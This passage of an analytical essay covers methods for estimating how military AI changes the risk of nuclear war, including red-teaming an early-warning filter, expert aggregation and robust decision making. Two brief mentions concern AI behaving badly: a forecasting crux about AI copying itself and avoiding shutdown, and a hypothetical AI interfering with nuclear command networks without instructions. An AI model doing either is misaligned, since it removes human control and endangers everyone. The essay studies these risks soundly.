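Three senators added their own views to the committee's report. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong should consist of people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop said nobody could judge the panel's quality without asking whether it was right. He said the official estimates had for years predicted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union built.

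Moynihan had a point, because a panel that represented every opinion might have reproduced the official consensus. But the conclusion of a panel chosen for its members' views depends mostly on who was chosen. A red team drawn from the most worried quarter of the nuclear experts in the 2024 survey would put the chance of catastrophe at 18.5 percent or more before reading any documents. A government that treated that estimate as an independent finding would count the team's starting opinion as new evidence.

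Team B also shows that the direction of a past error is a poor guide to the direction of the next. The official estimates may have been too low in the 1960s, as Wallop said, and too high by the late 1970s. Garthoff's chapter in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that official estimates often relied on "worst case" judgements already, so a worst-case panel gave policymakers more of the same kind of judgement. Two panels, one arguing that the estimate was too low and the other that it was too high, would have been a fairer test.

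### Whether structured techniques improve judgement

Intelligence agencies teach "structured analytic techniques" such as devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. In the second, an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this technique on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. Half had been trained in the technique and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. The researchers then reduced the mean error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaging several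 analysts' answers.

In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that such techniques usually target one bias, such as overconfidence, and nobody checks whether they cause the opposite bias. They also argued that splitting a problem into many small judgements may add random error.

However, the tribal problem had a known answer and a complete list of possibilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on the technique to weigh known hypotheses, but weak evidence on whether a premortem can find a failure that nobody had listed. The evidence for training in forecasting is stronger. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training in base rates and other principles of probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent.

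### Opponents who design the test together

Participants in adversarial collaborations generally value them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theory. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these opinions are probably more favourable than average.

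The closest precedent for a dispute about AI and nuclear war is a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

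The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate caused only part of this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of the public and political attention that followed the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups expected different speeds of change. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

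One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

A crux can narrow a dispute only if the two sides expect different answers. For example, one expert might give a 60 percent chance that an AI filter would make early warning less safe, while another gives 10 percent. They agree to test the filter on unusual signals. The first expert thinks the filter has an 80 percent chance of failing the test, and the second thinks it has a 20 percent chance.

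| Test result | Worried expert | Other expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| The filter fails | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| The filter passes | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Either result brings the experts closer, because each result surprises one of them. If they had agreed on how likely the filter was to fail, the average gap after the test could not have been smaller than 50 points, because each expert's present view is the average of the views they would hold after the two results, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Another obstacle in the 2023 project was that the questions that mattered most to one group were mostly different from those that mattered to the other.

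### Reviewing a claim about early warning

A red team could start with the claim that AI lowers the risk of false alarms. The nuclear specialist Austin Long has defended this claim, but others at the February 2026 roundtable doubted it. In a premortem, the team would imagine that it is 2035 and that more false alarms are reaching a country's leaders than before it installed an AI filter.

One explanation could be a signal that was missing from the training data. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when it detected the moon rising over Norway. If a filter makes no mistakes on 10,000 recorded events, its error rate on similar events could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about one false alarm every three years if there were 1,000 such events a year. The test also doesn't measure how often the filter would fail on new kinds of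 events, as the moonrise was for the radar.

Officers might also come to trust the filter too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit. Those with a computer aid that was usually right noticed 59 percent of the events it missed, while those without one noticed 97 percent. Officers might also accept more of the false alarms that remain, which could undo the benefit of having fewer. Suppose the old system raises ten false alarms a year and officers forward 1 percent of them to leaders, who then receive one every ten years. If a filter cuts the alarms to two a year but officers forward 10 percent, leaders receive one every five years.

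A fault in one component could also affect every sensor's report. This is the same problem of shared causes that arises in risk models. On 9 November 1979, displays at several American command posts showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. If every sensor's data reached the crew through a single filter, the crew could lose that check.

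The red team can turn each explanation into a test.

| Possible failure | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar signals | Remove one kind of past false alarm from the training data, then test the filter on it | The filter reports an attack more often than the old system does |
| Too much trust | Plant false alarms in simulated shifts, with and without the filter | Crews with the filter accept so many more that the benefit disappears |
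| A shared fault | Corrupt one common part, such as a clock or data feed | Supposedly separate warnings change together |

The red team should also check whether the filter reduces false alarms by missing real attacks. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the people and the software together in realistic conditions, and checking for drift, a change in performance over time. One successful trial is not enough, because a new type of missile could cause drift.

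Before each test, supporters and critics can write down how likely they think each result is. For failures that appear only in service, they can forecast how many alarms in the first two years will come from kinds of signal missing from the training data. Much of this evidence would be secret, so the forecasters would need security clearances.

The red team can also report how much of the question the evidence leaves open. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests rating the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose the team assigns 30 percent of its confidence to evidence that the filter helps and 10 percent to evidence that it doesn't, and can't assign the other 60 percent to either side. Support for the claim that the filter helps is then between 30 and 90 percent, and reporting that range is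 more informative than reporting only its midpoint of 60 percent.

Even a count of the failures found can be misleading. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the filter, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, the total would be about

$$\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. If the teams had similar training and 9 flaws were on both lists, the same formula would give a total of about 13, and the teams would wrongly conclude that they had found every flaw.

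None of these figures indicates how often the filter would fail in service, because the red team chose signals that it expected to cause trouble. If the team fooled the filter in 40 out of 100 attempts, and such signals made up one in a million of those the sensors receive, they would cause a failure about once in every 2.5 million signals. The red team can measure the 40 percent failure rate, but the one-in-a-million frequency has to come from operating records or, for signals that nobody has seen yet, from expert judgement.

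## Combining the evidence and acting on it

None of these methods alone can estimate AI's overall effect on nuclear risk, but analysts can combine them. Scenario writers and red teams identify pathways to war, and researchers use wargames to compare how players behave with and without an AI system. Experts estimate the probabilities, and analysts can give more weight to those who score better on questions with known answers.

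Suppose the question is how AI changes the risk from false alarms, and a red team has planted false alarms in simulated shifts with and without an AI filter. Three experts study the results and estimate that AI would multiply the risk of war from false alarms by 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5. The plain average is 1.53. If their scores on test questions earn them weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the average becomes

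$$0.5\times 0.8+0.3\times 1.3+0.2\times 2.5 = 1.29$$

Each piece of evidence should count only once. These experts had already seen the results of the simulated shifts, so an analyst who raised their average estimate because crews accepted more alarms in those shifts would be counting the same evidence twice.

### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. It compares the risk of nuclear catastrophe up to 2045 if armed forces adopt AI as expected with the baseline risk if they keep only the AI they had in 2026. The analyst divides the baseline among three pathways to war and gives each a multiplier, which is AI's relative risk for that pathway. If pathway $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the baseline and a multiplier $m_i$, the overall relative risk is

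$$RR=\sum_i w_i m_i$$

| Pathway | Share of baseline | AI multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 25% | 1.3 | 0.325 |
| Deliberate escalation | 60% | 1.1 | 0.660 |
| Unauthorised or accidental use | 15% | 0.8 | 0.120 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.105 |

An expert might choose 1.3 for false alarms because shorter decision times and shared faults seem likely to outweigh better filtering. They might choose 1.1 for deliberate escalation because they fear that missile submarines will become more vulnerable, but expect better monitoring of arms agreements to partly offset this. The 0.8 for unauthorised or accidental use is based on the assumption that AI helps find faulty parts and keep hackers out.

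The pathways must not overlap, or the analyst will count some wars twice. Overlap is hard to avoid, though. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists seven types of routes to nuclear war: preventive, pre-emptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting. If it did so by faking a missile attack, the war would also be misinformed. The analyst needs a rule for such cases, and in this example any launch on a mistaken warning counts as a false alarm.

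The total of 1.105 means that AI raises the risk by 10.5 percent. That is about 0.5 percentage points on the 5 percent baseline of the median expert in the 2024 survey, and about 0.1 percentage points on the superforecasters' 1 percent baseline. The relative and absolute figures are both correct, but they can leave very different impressions. The National Academies committee gives a similar example from American coal mining, where accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell while deaths per 1,000 employees rose, because each miner was producing more coal.

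### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes as the inputs vary. The experts' multipliers might, for example, range from 0.7 to 2.5 for false alarms, 0.9 to 1.4 for deliberate escalation, and 0.6 to 1.5 for unauthorised or accidental use.

| What changes | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false-alarm multiplier | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
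| Only the deliberate-escalation multiplier | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| Only the unauthorised or accidental multiplier | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.89 |

With all three multipliers at their limits, AI could lower the risk by about a fifth or raise it by about 70 percent, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The false-alarm multiplier matters most because the experts disagree about it so much, even though false alarms make up only a quarter of the baseline. The shares matter much less, since moving 15 percentage points from deliberate escalation to false alarms raises the total only from 1.105 to 1.135.

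The best target for policy may differ from the best subject for research. A change of 0.1 in the deliberate-escalation multiplier moves the total by 0.06, while the same change in the false-alarm multiplier moves it by only 0.025. A government that could reduce either multiplier by the same amount at the same cost should therefore start with deliberate escalation.

All three multipliers are unlikely to be at their limits at once. An analyst can allow for this by drawing each multiplier at random thousands of times, as Barrett, Baum and Hostetler did in their false-alarm model. Suppose each multiplier is most likely to be near the expert's central figure, with values becoming steadily less likely towards the ends of the range. The average total is then 1.20, higher than 1.105 because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The chance that AI lowers the overall risk is about 4 percent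 if the three multipliers vary independently, and about 14 percent if they rise and fall together. They might well move together, because more reliable software would help on every pathway, but the experts' answers do not show how closely.

### What the sum leaves out

AI could change how often crises happen, as well as what happens in them. Suppose every war from a false alarm or deliberate escalation starts in a crisis, and the experts' multipliers cover only what happens once a crisis has begun. If AI makes crises 20 percent more common, the total rises to

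$$1.2\times(0.325+0.660)+0.120=1.30$$

If AI makes crises 10 percent rarer, the total falls to 1.01, and nearly all of the added risk disappears. The survey question has to specify whether to include changes in the number of crises, because otherwise only some experts will include them.

Pathways can also affect each other. If a state fears that a rival can use AI to find its submarines, it may be more willing to act on a doubtful warning. If this raised the false-alarm multiplier from 1.3 to 1.8, the total would rise to 1.23. Submarine specialists and early-warning specialists could each answer correctly about their own field and still miss this effect.

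If AI creates a pathway that had no risk in the baseline world, a multiplier cannot represent it, because multiplying zero still gives zero. An example would be an AI system that could interfere with a nuclear command network without instructions from any government. The analyst would have to add this risk in percentage points. An extra 0.1 points would be a relative increase of 2 percent on a 5 percent baseline, but 10 percent on a 1 percent baseline. This is one reason why, as the National Academies committee notes, analysts usually need an absolute risk to calculate a relative one.

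Finally, the panel may not have imagined what AI will be able to do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an unforeseen capability that would triple the overall risk. The average relative risk becomes

$$0.9\times 1.105+0.1\times 3=1.29$$

That one possibility adds more risk than everything in the original table combined. An unforeseen capability that halved the risk would bring the average down to 1.04. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of these possibilities well, but leaving them out treats their probabilities as zero, which is hard to defend when forecasters have underestimated AI progress so badly.

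### Choosing when people disagree about the odds

Governments have to make decisions about AI, such as whether to use it in early warning, before anyone settles these questions. The National Academies committee doubted that AI was well suited to decisions in a nuclear crisis, because there is so little data to learn from, but it listed surveillance and warning among the areas where AI might support such decisions.

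Ordinary decision analysis means assigning a probability to each possible future and picking the option with the best average result. This works poorly if the people involved disagree about the probabilities, or even about how actions lead to consequences, which RAND calls "deep uncertainty". In robust decision making, analysts start with the options, test each one against many possible futures, and look for one that does acceptably in most or all of them. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that analysts use computers in this method to help people make better decisions rather than to improve predictions.

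RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a method with four steps. Analysts and decision-makers define the options and goals, run the options through many cases, look for the conditions under which each option fails, and compare the trade-offs. They can then improve an option and test it again. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used the method to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures.

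Suppose a government has three options for early warning. It can keep its present system, add an AI filter as a second opinion while crews still see each sensor's data directly, or let the filter merge all the data into a single warning. The table gives invented figures for the risk of war from false alarms in four futures, relative to the risk with the present system today.

| Option | Filter works as tested | Crews trust it too much | One fault corrupts all its data | Rivals' missiles leave less time |
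|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Add a second opinion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Merge all the data | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

If the government will accept an increase in risk of no more than 25 percent in any of these futures, only the second opinion qualifies. Merging the data is much better if the filter works as tested, but it triples the risk if one fault corrupts all the data. Even keeping the present system exceeds the limit if faster missiles leave crews less time to check a warning. Officials could therefore choose the second opinion without agreeing on which future is most likely.

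The filter is a robust option only if crews continue to use it as a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists recommends preventing "function creep", in which software with a limited role gradually takes on more sensitive ones. If there were an even chance that crews would eventually rely on the filter alone, the average risk in the future with a corrupting fault would be 2.0, and the option would fail the government's test. The government could therefore require direct sensor displays in every warning centre. It could also plant false alarms in training each year and withdraw the filter if crews began to accept more of them.

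Robust decision making still requires judgement about probabilities, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. An opponent of any option can imagine a future that rules it out. The robust choice can also have a higher average risk than the alternative. If there were a 90 percent chance that the filter would work as tested and the other futures shared the remaining 10 percent equally, the average risk would be 0.63 for merging the data and 0.82 for the second opinion. People who were confident in those probabilities would have good reason to reject the robust choice.

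The table also covers only false alarms. A filter could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack, and an adversary who expected this might fear retaliation less. Any resulting rise in the risk of deliberate escalation would matter a lot, because that pathway accounts for more than twice as much of the baseline risk as false alarms do.

### What to find out before deciding

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. Information that couldn't change the decision usually has little value.

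Anthony Barrett, who helped create the false-alarm model, applied the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). His paper *Value of GCR Information* (2017) uses a deliberately simple example with two ways to spend money. Tracking asteroids and redirecting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion. Storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion but would also help after a nuclear war.

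If the analysis left out nuclear war, asteroid tracking had a 99.9 percent chance of being more cost-effective than food storage. With nuclear war included, food storage had an 80 percent chance of being more cost-effective. Perfect information about the risks and measures was worth $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it. Including nuclear war made it much less clear which option was better, so research was more likely to change the choice.

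Barrett measured risk reduction per dollar to avoid putting a dollar value on human survival. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, which would make an ordinary cost-benefit calculation almost meaningless. His results depend on rough assumptions, and he presents them only as an illustration.

In the early-warning example, suppose the four futures in the table have probabilities of 40, 20, 10 and 30 percent, from left to right. The average risks are 1.18 for the present system, 0.96 for the second opinion and 1.04 for merging the data, so the government should choose the second opinion. If it could learn which future was coming before it chose, the average would be

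$$0.4\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.9+0.1\times 1.0+0.3\times 0.8=0.72$$

Perfect information would therefore lower the average from 0.96 to 0.72, a reduction of 0.24. False alarms account for a quarter of the baseline, so this reduction equals 6 percent of the total risk, or 0.3 percentage points on a 5 percent baseline and 0.06 percentage points on a 1 percent baseline.

The government could get the full benefit of perfect information without knowing exactly which of the four futures it faces. Merging the data is best if the filter works as tested or if missiles leave less time. A second opinion is at least as good as any other option if crews would trust the filter too much or if one fault could corrupt all its data. A trial that reliably showed whether either of these problems would occur would therefore be enough to identify the best option. Reliable intelligence about rivals' missiles alone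 would be worth 0.12, half as much as the trial.

Real trials can give wrong answers. If this one were right only four times in five, its value would fall from 0.24 to about 0.13. Waiting a year would still be justified. If the risk is constant over 20 years, the loss from keeping the present system for one more year instead of using the second opinion is about 0.01, roughly a twelfth of the trial's value.

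Research can also leave people less certain. The National Academies committee points out that an analysis may uncover a new way for a system to fail. For example, a trial might show that crews ignore the direct sensor displays whenever the filter is on. The range of estimates for the second opinion would then widen, but the government would have learned about the problem before a real alarm.

### Whether officials should use numbers at all

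Many people object to putting these judgements into numbers. A figure such as 1.105 looks precise, although it comes from three rough guesses. Williams and colleagues favour numerical forecasts but accept that numbers can make a forecast look more certain than the evidence supports. They advise forecasters to explain how confident they are and how they reached their estimates.

Officials who avoid numbers still reason about probabilities. The US military told Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance" of success, without saying that it put the chance at 30 percent. In the Cuban missile crisis a year later, according to a history that the Carnegie Endowment cites, hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted to make nuclear war as unlikely as possible. Both sides were comparing probabilities, but without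 numbers they could not easily tell whether they disagreed about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

The reported estimate of a 50 percent chance of nuclear use over Kherson in 2022 shows that numbers can be both influential and dangerous. After a briefing on the intelligence, President Biden reportedly spoke of a nuclear "Armageddon", and the United States apparently began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Fear of nuclear use also made Washington reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in early 2025 that "nothing is more serious", even if the possibility had only risen "from 5 to 15 per cent".

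However, the 50 percent applied only if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops. If the chance of encirclement had been 20 percent, the chance of nuclear use by that route would have been 10 percent. People also sometimes say "50 percent" to mean they have no idea. Russia withdrew its troops from the city that November, so the condition was never met and nobody can score the forecast. A warning without a number would have been no easier to score, and officials might have understood it in very different ways.

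There is good evidence that precise forecasts contain useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts became less accurate when the researchers replaced exact numbers with broad ranges similar to verbal categories. A forecaster's choice of 30 percent rather than 40 therefore usually conveyed real information. But the finding may not extend to very small risks such as nuclear catastrophe, where nobody can test the forecasts.

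Expressing probabilities as numbers also affects decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, which is evidence against the worry that numbers make leaders reckless. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the poorer forecasters.

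Brief training may help officials estimate nuclear risks. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Training this short is worth trying before officials make such estimates, although it may have less effect in a crisis.

The National Academies study grew out of the dispute. According to Johns Hopkins APL, it followed from Martin Hellman's proposal that leading scientific bodies estimate how often deterrence would fail. Congress ordered the study in defence legislation for 2020, but the task did not include estimating the risk.

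When he briefed the committee, Hellman suggested a simple way to estimate nuclear risk. He starts with upper and lower limits that seem absurd, then moves them closer together by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer easily rule out the values that remain. A risk of 1 percent a day is plainly too high, because the chance of getting through a year would be under 3 percent. He considers one in a million a year plainly too low. From this reasoning and evidence such as the Cuban missile crisis, he estimates the risk at roughly 1 percent a year.

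The National Academies committee thought the approach deserved more study but noted that nobody had tested it widely. The approach's upper limit is much better supported than its lower one, because rejecting a figure as low as one in a million depends on judging how close past crises came to war.

In the second phase of the study, the National Academies committee found many US government analyses of particular nuclear risks but few of the overall risk. The committee wrote in the summary that the relevance of overall estimates to policy was unclear, because they are so uncertain and leaders differ in how much risk they will accept. It was more positive about narrower questions, such as whether a communications system works as intended. It also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain (National Academies, in the report's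 conclusions).

This division makes sense for AI too. Relative risks are enough to choose between two warning systems, but not to split a budget between nuclear safety and, say, preventing pandemics. If a government refuses to state an absolute estimate, its budget still reflects somebody's guess.

How analysts present an estimate also affects how people react to it. The National Academies committee reports that people tend to find a 1 percent chance less alarming than a 1 in 100 chance, because "1 in 100" makes them picture the one case. People may also trust a precise estimate more than a range, which tempts analysts to leave out the uncertainty. In the worked example, an official might find "AI raises the risk by 10.5 percent" more convincing than "AI could lower the risk by a fifth or raise it by 70 percent, mostly depending on how it affects false alarms". But the official can learn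 only from the second statement how little the experts know and which question to investigate before buying the system.
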